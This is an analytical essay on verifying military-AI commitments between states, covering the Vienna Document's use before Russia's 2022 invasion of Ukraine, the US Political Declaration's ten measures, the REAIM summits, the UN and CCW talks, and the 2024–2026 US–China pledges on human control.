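Ukraine used Chapter III during the first build-up, in 2021. Rosa Hernández (2023) reports in *Russia Reneges on Military Data Sharing Commitment* that Russia refused to answer, insisting that it had no obligation to, but accepted a Swiss inspection in the Voronezh and Belgorod regions. In early 2022, Russia stopped hosting inspections and evaluation visits, citing the COVID-19 pandemic.

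On 26 January 2022 Russian officials told the OSCE's Forum for Security Co-operation, which handles military questions, that an upcoming exercise with Belarus was below the notification thresholds. A week later they dismissed talk of an imminent invasion as "hysteria". In a British statement to the same forum, *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations*, Narayan (2026) described this as reassurance without transparency.

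Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then queried Belarus about the exercise, called Union Resolve 2022. Belarus joined a dialogue, but the European Union's delegation complained that it withheld adequate information on the numbers, size and scope of the activity. Ukraine sent a query to Russia on 11 February, according to Defense News' *Ukraine joins Baltic nations in OSCE query of Russian troop movements* (2022). Ukraine asked for the purpose, exact location and end date of the Russian activities, and for the units' number, type and chain of command.

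When the 48 hours ended, Foreign Minister Dmytro Kuleba said that Russia had failed to respond, and he asked for a meeting, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine requests OSCE meeting over Russia's military build-up*. The Russian foreign ministry said that it sent a formal reply on 14 February. In the reply, quoted in Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*, Russia denied conducting any significant military activity that required notice. It argued that Chapter III therefore did not apply and said that it would not attend any meetings.

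This answer confused two rules. The duty to give advance notice depends on the numbers in the table, but Chapter III sets no numerical threshold and applies to any activity that is militarily significant. The text does not define that term, so the state under suspicion could deny that its activity qualified. Ukraine replied with a long list of weapons and asked whether anyone could doubt their significance.

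Russia stayed away from the meeting on 15 February, which 44 states attended, and from the joint meeting three days later. During the second meeting, it used the document's message system to accuse Ukraine of distracting the members from what Russia called an armed solution to Ukraine's internal conflict. Russia's full-scale invasion began on 24 February.

### The build-up was visible and its purpose was not

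Other states could easily see the forces. At the joint meeting, recorded in OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022), Ukraine estimated them at 126,500 to 150,000 troops, with more than 1,800 tanks and about 430 combat aircraft. The troop figure is at least 14 times the threshold for notifying an exercise, and the tank figure is about seven times. These totals make it hard to argue that nothing significant was happening, but they do not prove that Russia broke the notification rule, which counts only forces in one exercise under one command.

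Others could check Ukraine's claims against public evidence. Fox News illustrated its report on the query with a commercial satellite image of tents and shelters at a training ground in Crimea. When Russian officials said that some units were going home, Canada's delegation replied that open-source satellite images indicated more battalions were still arriving. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, had kept a public list of warning signs since November 2021. On 19 February, in *Ukraine Conflict Update 2* (2022), the institute judged that Russia had enough forces to attack and would probably do so before 21 February. The invasion began on 24 February, a few days later than predicted.

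The query was meant to establish the purpose of the build-up, which the images could not show because an army massed for invasion looks much like one massed to frighten a government into concessions. Even on 18 February, Germany and France promised to hold Russia to its announcement that troops would return to base, but said they had seen no convincing sign of it.

Russia's refusal to answer could not by itself show that an invasion was coming, because Russia had also refused in 2021 and no invasion followed that year. Canada's delegation still thought the refusal was revealing, and asked what Russia had to hide if its claims were true. The end of inspections was probably a better clue. The pandemic was a weak excuse for closing the country to inspectors in January 2022, since it had not prevented the Swiss visit in 2021.

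### The document's present standing

The Vienna Document remains formally in force, but Russia no longer supplies the data that the baseline depends on. Russia announced this in a letter of 16 January 2023, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023). Rosa Hernández found that by the following month 50 states had filed their data and four more had filed late. Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had sent nothing for years.

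In *Implementation of OSCE politico-military commitments*, Kravchenko (2025) gave the Russian delegation's two reasons for withholding data. He said that the data would reach states that do not comply themselves, such as Ukraine and the Czech Republic, and that Russia's opponents pass information about Russian sites to a "third party", evidently Ukraine, which uses it for strikes. The second reason has some force in wartime, because a list of bases can be used to choose targets, but it can't explain why Russia refused to answer before the war began. Kravchenko also listed late notices and missing invitations from more than a dozen Western states, so the lapses may not all be on one side, though the United States said in 2023 that it was meeting all its commitments.

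Proposals to modernise the document continue. Graef (2025) argues that drones and long-range precision weapons pose new problems for measures like the document's, and that the OSCE could reassess its rules on notifying and observing exercises. A unit armed with either can do great damage with far fewer than 9,000 soldiers. In June 2026 the OSCE's secretary general, Feridun Sinirlioğlu, proposed putting more weight on destabilising behaviour than on troop numbers, and replacing the exchange of old data with a shared, continuously updated picture (Vindobona, *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control*, 2026).

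However, the OSCE decides by consensus, and on 4 December 2026 Russia and Belarus declared that conditions were not right even to discuss updating conventional arms control. Their declaration, described in La Nouvelle Tribune's *OSCE : la Russie et la Biélorussie dénoncent la militarisation de l'Europe* (2026), also asked NATO and EU states to respect international law to prevent incidents at sea and in the air.

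### Miotto's case for extending the measures to AI

Nicolò Miotto of the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre accepts that nobody will amend the Vienna Document soon. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that states inside and outside the OSCE should still borrow from it for voluntary measures on military AI. He limits the idea to AI that improves the kinds of weapon the document already covers, such as tanks and combat aircraft, and leaves out warships and nuclear command.

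Miotto argues that no military wants to show a rival the weaknesses of its software, and that even if one did, engineers are unsure how to test whether an AI system will behave as its designers intended. He therefore focuses on the hardware that carries the software. If a state sends drones with autonomous navigation to gather intelligence along a border, he reasons, its neighbour may care less about how well the software works than about why the drones are there. Rules about deployment can address that worry without anyone reading the code.

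He borrows four main practices from the document:

- States would include AI in what they tell each other about defence plans, budgets and doctrine, and discuss it at the seminars where senior officers already meet.
- When an AI system causes a dangerous incident, such as a drone straying across a border, a named contact would quickly explain what happened.
- States would share records of such incidents.
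- A state that fields a new type of AI-equipped weapon would demonstrate it to the others.

Miotto cites the 16 voluntary cyber security measures that OSCE members adopted between 2013 and 2016 as evidence that rivals can agree on such things. The measures are fair evidence that states will exchange policy papers, but he also notes that states which distrust each other are unlikely to let rivals observe their cyber exercises.

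The focus on hardware works well for answering the neighbour's question about why the drones are there. It is less useful for checking a promise of human control, because a drone's appearance does not show who or what picks its targets, and a demonstration shows only how the system behaved that day, under conditions its owner chose. As with uncrewed vessels at sea, the neighbour would have to trust the owner's account of a malfunction, but a quick explanation through the incident contact might still stop a commander from shooting.

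### A draft for military AI

Miotto's recommendations do not use the Chapter III query about unusual activities, and he sets aside the observation of exercises as too intrusive. An AI version closer to the whole Vienna procedure would need three rules, each with something to count in place of troops and tanks:

| Rule | What outsiders could count | What has no visible quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Declare each year which units use AI, and for what | Uncrewed craft, launchers and control stations at each base | Software that finds or ranks targets in a headquarters |
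| Give 42 days' notice of large exercises with autonomous systems | Uncrewed craft in the air or at sea at one time | How much those craft decide for themselves |
| Answer a query about unusual activity within 48 hours | Craft outside their declared areas, or far more flights than usual | A change in who or what approves an attack |

The yearly declaration could use a few fixed categories, such as steering craft, recognising targets, ranking them and releasing weapons. For the last two, each state would also report whether a person must approve every attack and how many people hold that authority. An evaluation team could check the drones against the list much as it checks tanks, though small drones are easier to hide. In a headquarters, the team could count the officers on duty but could not tell whether they read what they approved. Computing workload might replace a visible quantity there,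 but ordinary office work would also add to it.

Suppose states had to give notice of any exercise in which at least 200 uncrewed craft operated at once under one command. A neighbour's radar operators could often count that many, at least if the craft were large and flew high enough. They could not see which were autonomous, so the rule would have to cover every uncrewed craft. Otherwise a state could avoid it by calling its swarm remotely piloted. States would then send notices about many exercises that had little to do with AI. The exercises that matter most for a norm about human approval may be those in which staff officers practise approving targets that a model has picked. The rule would miss these, because they can be held without launching any craft.

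The query needs a clearer trigger than "militarily significant". For example, the text might let any state ask for an explanation when more than 50 uncrewed craft operate within 20 kilometres of its border outside a notified exercise. The suspected state could then no longer reply that nothing significant was happening, at least where its neighbour had a radar record, though it could still refuse to answer, as Russia did.

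A software update is harder to detect. Suppose a state declares 400 attack drones at one base and says that none can fire without an operator's approval. Technicians then install an update that lets the drones choose targets whenever the radio link fails. Satellites would still photograph the same 400 drones beside the same antennas, and a visiting evaluation team would find the count correct. A neighbouring state would see nothing unusual to ask about, although the force would now behave quite differently in a war, when jamming would cut many of the links. To become more threatening, Russia had to move tanks, artillery and aircraft towards Ukraine in view of commercial satellites, whereas technicians could install this update without moving any drones and perhaps remove it before a visit.

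The small quota of inspections makes the problem worse. Three visits a year can be useful for monitoring troops because satellite images show inspectors where to go. Inspectors looking for software changes would have no such clue and would have to choose units at random. If one unit in a thousand had changed its software in breach of its declaration, three random visits would have about a 0.3% chance of reaching it, and the inspectors would still have to recognise the change.

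States could also promise to announce any update that changes how a weapon gets permission to fire. Outsiders would have nothing to count, so the promise would depend mostly on the owner's honesty, and the owner of a learned system may misjudge what retraining has changed. But the announcements would put specific, dated claims on record, and evidence from a defector or a crashed drone might later prove one false.

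## The Political Declaration on military AI, measure by measure

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a set of ten guidelines that the United States drafted and unveiled in February 2023. It covers all military AI, from weapons to payroll software. Like the Vienna Document, it is not a treaty, but it lacks that document's inspections, yearly exchange of data and procedure for asking another state to explain itself. Steene and Jenks (2023) reprint the text with a commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped to develop the Declaration.

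### Who endorsed it, and where Washington stands now

Thirty-two states had endorsed the Declaration by 1 November 2023. The number rose to 47 later that month (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*) and stood at 54 in March 2024, when the State Department hosted the first meeting of endorsing states. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) summarises that meeting. The endorsers include Britain, Japan, Australia, Singapore and Libya. The Blaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies* lists Brazil, China, India, Israel, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the states that had not endorsed. Even a perfect way of checking endorsers' compliance would therefore not cover China and Russia, whose militaries worry Washington most.

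The Trump administration's position on the Declaration is unclear, though its other choices suggest little support for it. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that told the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It replaced the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on the subject, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported the same month that the administration opposes working with international governing bodies on frameworks for AI, although it still talks to allies. DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, reminded senators of a promise to seek "verifiable and enforceable" arms control agreements, and the Declaration is neither. None of this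 amounts to a withdrawal, but the Declaration has no procedure for leaving, so a government that has lost interest can just stop mentioning it.

### The ten measures

All ten measures begin with "States should", and six of them contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". The table shortens their wording and keeps their original letters.

| Measure | What it governs | Evidence an outsider could obtain | What would count as a breach |
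|---|---|---|---|
| A. Ensure that the armed forces adopt these principles | Procedure | Published doctrine and policy | The forces never adopt them |
| B. Take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep the use of AI lawful | Procedure, with lawful conduct as its aim | Published review policy and the visible results of attacks | Taking no such steps |
| C. Have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems | Procedure | Published review rules and official testimony | Fielding such a system without senior oversight |
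| D. Take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias | Procedure and system properties | Almost none without access to the system | Taking no steps (a biased system alone is not proof) |
| E. Ensure that personnel exercise appropriate care | Procedure | Accident investigations, if the state releases them | Carelessness, which has no agreed definition |
| F. Make methods, data and documentation auditable by the state's own defence staff | Procedure | Leaks, or public reports by the state's own auditors | The state's own auditors cannot trace how a system came about |
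| G. Train the people who use AI or approve its use | Procedure | Manuals and course descriptions | Untrained people use a system or approve its use |
| H. Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | System properties and procedure | Procurement notices and contracts | Fielding a system with no stated use and, arguably, using it for something else |
| I. Test systems rigorously across their life cycle | Procedure and system properties | Published test policy, but rarely results | Skipping tests, or missing the loss of a safety feature |
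| J. Build in safeguards against failures, such as a way to shut systems down | System properties | Malfunctions large enough to see from outside | Fielding a system without such safeguards (a malfunction alone is not proof) |

None of the measures mainly governs conduct that outsiders can see. Measure B comes closest, because outsiders can sometimes recognise an unlawful attack, but states following it need only take precautions, not guarantee a result. A force that reviewed a weapon carefully may therefore have complied even if it still hit the wrong building.

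Measure F uses the words "transparent" and "auditable", but Steene and Jenks explain that it does not require a state to let anyone outside its own defence establishment audit anything. A government could therefore comply fully without showing its rivals anything.

The American strike on the school in Minab shows how hard it would be to prove a breach even after a disaster. Officials reportedly blamed the strike partly on heavy reliance on AI, which sounds like automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much and accept its recommendations without enough scrutiny. But measure G requires only that states train people well enough to reduce this risk. If every officer involved had taken a good course and still trusted the machine too much, the United States would have complied with the measure. To prove a breach, an accuser would need the training records of people whose names are probably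 secret.

After the ten measures, endorsing states also undertake to make their commitment public and to "release appropriate information" about how they carry it out. This is the promise outsiders can most easily check, since anyone can see whether a government has published something. But a government that has published nothing can say that nothing was appropriate. A fixed minimum would help, such as requiring each endorser to report every year how many high-consequence systems it had fielded and the date a senior official had reviewed each one. Rivals could not confirm the figures by satellite, but a leaked document or a crashed drone of an unlisted type could contradict them. States could agree to this requirement without changing any of the ten measures.

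### "Explicit, well-defined uses"

Steene and Jenks give a practical reason for measure H. The vaguer a system's purpose, the more likely it is to do things nobody intended, and the harder it is for engineers to test. The measure suits a system with one job. For example, a navy might state that a program classifies sonar contacts as mines or harmless objects in water less than 60 metres deep. Anyone who had read that statement and learned that the navy was using the program to find submarines in the deep ocean could identify a departure from it.

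A frontier AI system is harder to describe in this way because armed forces buy it for its generality. One of the Pentagon's stated purposes for such systems is decision support, which includes both summarising fuel reports and ranking targets. Hardly any use would fall outside a definition that broad.

The state could instead define the use of each deployment. Since measure H applies to all military AI, each of the more than 100,000 custom agents on the Pentagon's general platform would need a definition. At ten minutes each, writing them would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly nine years for one person. A large ministry could manage that. Checking that users kept to the definitions would be a much bigger job, and commanders would press for exceptions as soon as a war made some other use attractive. Officials therefore have good reason to write definitions so broad that nobody can break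 them.

The state also chooses how broad the definition is and need not publish it. Outsiders learned from the court filing about the Maven targeting system, for instance, that American forces had used a version of Grok in the Iran war. Without a published definition, they could not tell whether this was the use the Pentagon had approved, a later extension of it or an improvisation.

### Testing across the life cycle

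Measure I calls for "appropriate and rigorous" testing, and Steene and Jenks take this to mean that testing should increase with the harm a failure could do. The measure contains no numbers, so two honest governments could test the same weapon very differently and both claim to comply.

The arithmetic of random inspections also applies to tests. A tester who sees 300 independent trials and no failures can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At 1%, a system that proposed 13,000 targets would get about 130 of them wrong. The tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to bring the limit down to 0.1%. Those trials also have to resemble real use, because trials on clear summer images don't show much about how the system performs in fog.

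Testing systems "across their entire life-cycles" is the more demanding part. A conventional shell does not change between the test range and the battlefield, but engineers may retrain a learned system every month. If each new version needed 3,000 trials, a single system would need 36,000 a year. A force could reasonably run fewer after a small update, but only if its engineers know what the update changed, and with a learned system they may not. Under the measure, states should also make sure, for example by monitoring, that "critical safety features" have not degraded in systems that keep learning in use. It does not name these features. A state that listed them in advance would at least have made a specific commitment.

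Outsiders can read a published testing policy and count the staff and ranges used for testing. They are unlikely to see the results, since knowing the conditions in which a weapon fails would help an enemy defeat it. Rivals would mostly have to wait for accidents to judge whether the tests were adequate, and even well-tested systems can have accidents.

### Detecting and stopping unintended behaviour

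Measure J calls for safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. Steene and Jenks give the example of AI-enabled monitoring and self-destruct systems on space rockets, which react faster than a person watching a screen and pressing a button. These systems act without waiting for anyone's approval, so measure J is not a rule about human control.

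A rocket is unusually easy to monitor because its engineers know the planned path in advance. The monitoring system can compare the actual path with it and act when the gap grows too large. Software that picks out military vehicles has no such reference, because its task is to determine whether the object in the image is an army truck or an ambulance. A monitor trained on similar pictures may make the same mistake, so a useful monitor needs a separate source of information, such as another sensor or a person who knows the area. It also needs to detect the error early enough to prevent harm, which may be possible when a drone strays and can be switched off, but switching off targeting software after a strike can protect only later targets.

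The word "unintended" is also hard for an outsider to apply, because only the owner of a drone that crosses a border knows what it was meant to do. If the safeguard works, the neighbour sees the drone enter briefly and turn back. If the drone flies on, the safeguard may have failed, the owner may have sent the drone deliberately, or there may never have been a safeguard. A state could prove by demonstration that a shutdown command exists, but it would hesitate to reveal how the command works, because an enemy who could imitate it could disable the whole fleet.

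### The summits on responsible military AI

The Declaration made its debut at REAIM, a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain started by the Netherlands and South Korea. More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the outcome of the first summit in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 endorsed the outcome of the second in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by two researchers at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, gives these counts and describes the decline that followed.

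Only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed its declaration at the meeting, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The United States and China did not sign. The official list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45 countries. It includes the nuclear-armed states Britain, France and Pakistan, but not Russia, India or Israel. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments face a prisoner's dilemma because they want responsible limits but do not want to restrain themselves while their adversaries go ahead.

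REAIM's (2026) outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, goes further than the Declaration on a few measures that another state could check. It encourages each government to name a national contact for responsible military AI, and a foreign diplomat can find out whether that person exists and responds. It also suggests visits to facilities or centres of excellence and arrangements for communicating in a crisis. The wording is soft, since states are only to explore "opportunities for visits" where feasible and to consider the crisis arrangements. A visitor to a centre of excellence would also see research and training, not the use of AI in strikes.

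Its call for audit trails, incident reports and after-action reviews could matter more in the long run. States would keep these records for themselves, so for now rivals could not see them. RSIS notes that the document leaves out two recommendations from the summits' expert commission that would have been more useful to rivals: a binding agreement on human control over nuclear use and a permanent forum for dialogue. In February the RSIS researchers doubted whether there would be a fourth summit, but by October supporters had scheduled one for Nairobi in April 2027, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

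### The UN resolutions

The UN General Assembly has passed two resolutions on AI in the military domain, and so far their practical effect has been to get states to discuss the subject. In the 2024 resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Only 31 member states sent any, compared with 73 submissions from states in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons the year before (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). In the 2025 resolution, the Assembly arranged three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026. That resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi against.

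Neither resolution set up a reporting form, a register or inspections. The written submissions help outsiders a little, because they can question a government if it later changes the policy it put on record. But a rival would learn as much from a published defence strategy. PressAfrik reported that the American delegation said in the October 2026 debates that the UN was not the right place to discuss military superintelligence. The UN is therefore unlikely to create a checking system soon.

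### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. In early September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, as AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The treaty's review conference that November had to decide what to do with the text.

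The conference gave an expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, but did not authorise treaty negotiations. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's consensus rule allows a single objection to block a decision. Procedural disputes also stopped the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the existing convention, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Until the expert group produces an instrument, its work gives states no new rule to check compliance with.

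An agreed definition is still useful, because nobody can report a breach without knowing which weapons the rule covers. Bruun and colleagues describe how much single words mattered in the 2025 talks. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that can identify, select and engage targets by themselves. Most others thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and feared that adding "identify" would narrow the scope. If an operator told a drone to attack tanks in a certain valley and left it to choose among them, the drone's owner could argue that the operator had identified the targets and that the drone therefore fell outside the rule.

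Evidence from the battlefield would rarely settle that argument. A mine's fragments identify it as a mine, but the wreckage from an autonomous attack may look the same as that from a remotely piloted one. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) observes that public information does not always establish how far people took part in a given attack. Investigators might do better with a captured drone, if its memory survived and they could show that its owner had not changed the software since the attack. The negotiators have spent much of their effort on the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", and under such a rule an accused state could also dispute what the context required.

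### Do unverified principles change practice?

Supporters of these documents think they work slowly, through doctrine, purchasing rules and a shared vocabulary. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) called the Declaration a "blueprint for a growing consensus". The best evidence for this view comes from five regional meetings the summit organisers held in 2025. Afina, in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, reports that states in every region described progress since 2024, including new AI strategies, defence-specific rules, and better practice in procurement and legal review. She attributes this partly to sustained regional dialogue.

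This is evidence of movement, but it does little to show the cause. The states were describing themselves, and Afina's institute ran the meetings whose influence she praises. Armed forces that were buying AI in 2025 would have needed rules for it anyway. More convincing evidence would be a comparison of endorsers with similar countries that had not endorsed anything, or a case in which a ministry delayed or redesigned a weapon because it failed one of the measures.

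For the United States, the Declaration mostly restated existing Pentagon rules. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires the senior reviews in measure C, and the drafters based measure D on one of the Pentagon's ethical principles, so the United States could endorse both measures without changing anything. The Declaration could still have changed practice in countries without such rules, which would have had to write them.

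Critics think that such promises let governments look responsible without giving anything up. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for the Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, was milder. Quoted in The Blaze, he commended the State Department for continuing its discussions on ethical military AI, but said that the voluntary gathering of states was "about information sharing not policymaking" and that the countries whose military AI is most worrying were not present. The American record since 2025 partly supports the critics. A new administration changed course on military AI in the UN and at A Coruña, and the Declaration gave other endorsers no procedure for objecting. But a change in diplomacy does not prove that the Pentagon has stopped testing its weapons or training its officers, and outsiders have little evidence of whether it has.

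About half of the governments at A Coruña did not endorse a document with no legal force, which casts doubt on the claim that governments give up nothing by endorsing. Brekelmans's prisoner's dilemma would explain this if those governments expected the principles to restrain them, perhaps because their own parliaments, courts or allies would cite the text against them. RSIS instead attributes the low support to the summit's delay and the quarrels between Washington and Europe. Both explanations could be true. If the first is even partly right, the principles have some domestic force in countries where critics can use them, and much less in countries where nobody may criticise the army.

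Principles that nobody verifies today could also make verification easier later, as weak early measures did in nuclear arms control. An inspector can examine the approval of a strike only if somebody recorded it at the time. Armed forces that now start keeping audit trails for their own purposes will have records to show inspectors if a later agreement requires it. However, they will also hold the evidence of their own breaches, and the Declaration does not forbid them to delete it.

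## The US–China pledges to keep humans in military decisions

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Washington, Donald Trump and Xi extended this principle to major military operations two years later. China has endorsed neither the Political Declaration nor the last two REAIM texts, so these pledges are the closest the two rivals have come to a shared rule on military AI. Both pledges are very short, and the second does not appear in any published text.

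### The pledges side by side

The 2024 pledge covers only nuclear use, and one-line summaries of it differ. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes it as a pledge of human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* describes it as a promise never to give AI the authority to initiate a launch. A government could keep the second promise while using software to select which warnings reach the president. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) reported that experts at a workshop agreed that AI is already used in parts of nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signals processing. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the pledge an important point of convergence, but saw signs that both countries were integrating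 AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). In Washington in September, they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The passage of the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) contains no rule about who makes military decisions. Xi mentioned human control at the White House, but only in reference to AI development in general, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

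The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November and lasted an hour. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the understanding on military decisions in a television interview. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is much more general. In it, Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two men, and does not mention military decisions or report any remark by Trump about AI.

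| Occasion | What the account contains | Military decisions covered | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Biden and Xi | Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Nuclear use | A principle both leaders endorsed |
| September 2026, Trump and Xi | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, plus Xi's call for human control | None in particular | White House fact sheet and Xi's own remarks |
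| 19 November 2026, American account | A human involved in military decisions | "Any" decisions in one phrase, only "major" actions or operations in two others | Bessent's interview |
| 19 November 2026, Chinese account | AI always under human control | None in particular | Official report of Xi's remarks |

China's silence does not show that Bessent invented the understanding, since official reports of such meetings leave a lot out, and keeping AI always under human control would presumably include military AI. But if Washington accused Beijing of a breach, Chinese diplomats could reply that their record contains no such promise.

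On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had still explained how the understanding would work. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They also agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between the two countries, according to Xinhua. Xinhua's account does not indicate that the plan will cover AI, though it would be an obvious place to write the rule down.

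### Three versions of one rule

Bessent described the understanding in three ways within a few minutes, as The Straits Times quoted him. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These are different rules, and the same event could break one and comply with another:

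| Event | "Any military decisions" | Not "autonomous for major military actions" | No major operation "launched" without a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reroutes supply trucks without asking anyone | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| AI on a warship shoots down an incoming missile by itself | Breach, unless switching the system on counts as involvement | Probably no breach | No breach |
| A president orders an air campaign, and AI then picks and attacks every target | Breach | Probably a breach | No breach |
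| AI starts a large air campaign by itself | Breach | Breach | Breach |

The first version is so broad that armed forces would break it every day. A leader could comply with the third, which is very narrow, by giving one order at the start of a war. A government accusing its rival would cite the first version, and the accused government would answer with the third.

"Involved" is also a weak word. An analyst who labels satellite images is involved in a decision to strike, and so is an officer who refuses to authorise it. "Major" is undefined too. An attack that disables a single early-warning radar may use few weapons, but it could matter more than a thousand strikes on warehouses.

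Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council welcomed the understanding but told VOA that clear limits are necessary. He thinks that without them, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He also said there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Without such scenarios, negotiators would struggle to decide which operations should count as "major".

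### What each government means by human control

The Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapon systems is Directive 3000.09, whose current version dates from 2023. According to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), it requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A commander could exercise such judgment by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, then leave each shot to the software. The directive also has a waiver for senior officials, which critics see as a way for people to take themselves out of the loop.

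The directive does little to address the gravest cases. It excludes cyber capabilities, and Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists says it does not specifically apply to nuclear weapons either, according to Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*. Congress called for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions in Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025. Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* explains that, in the nuclear context, the phrase has historically meant that a person checks and analyses the information from warning and command systems. Under that meaning, a person must examine the evidence as well as make the final decision.

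Chinese officials use the word "control". In March 2026 the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, so his statement was partly a criticism of Washington. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* quotes him as objecting to "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions". At the A Coruña summit, Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry also called for human control of relevant weapon systems, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. None of these statements specifies which systems are relevant or how much influence is excessive.

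The vagueness may be deliberate. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) surveyed official, military and academic writing in China for *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, and identified the "strategic use of ambiguity" as one of three principles in the Chinese debate. Another is the primacy of human control led by the Communist Party. A system that picks its own targets might satisfy this principle if the Party's leaders decide how the army uses it. A Chinese scholar quoted by Fudan University suggests writing the principle of "ultimate human command and accountability" into international agreements. This too could permit a good deal of autonomy, because a commander can be accountable for an attack that software chose.

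Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, warns that both countries could use identical language to justify different levels of machine autonomy. Suppose both promise "meaningful human control". One takes this to mean that an officer approves every attack, while the other takes it to mean that an officer can stop any attack. The second country gives one supervisor 60 drones that each attack once an hour, which leaves an average of one minute to notice and stop a mistake. When the first country's intelligence service learns of this, it will report a breach, and the second country will sincerely deny it.

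Jiang wants the two governments to agree on a shared definition, but accepts in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that scholars still need to study actual military uses to learn what meaningful human control looks like in practice. Experts from both countries have met since 2019 in an unofficial dialogue run by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University. They found that they lacked common terms, so each team wrote its own glossary, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. By October 2025 they had not agreed on a single shared glossary. According to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025), the Chinese side had begun to define meaningful human control, while the American terminology did not include the concept.

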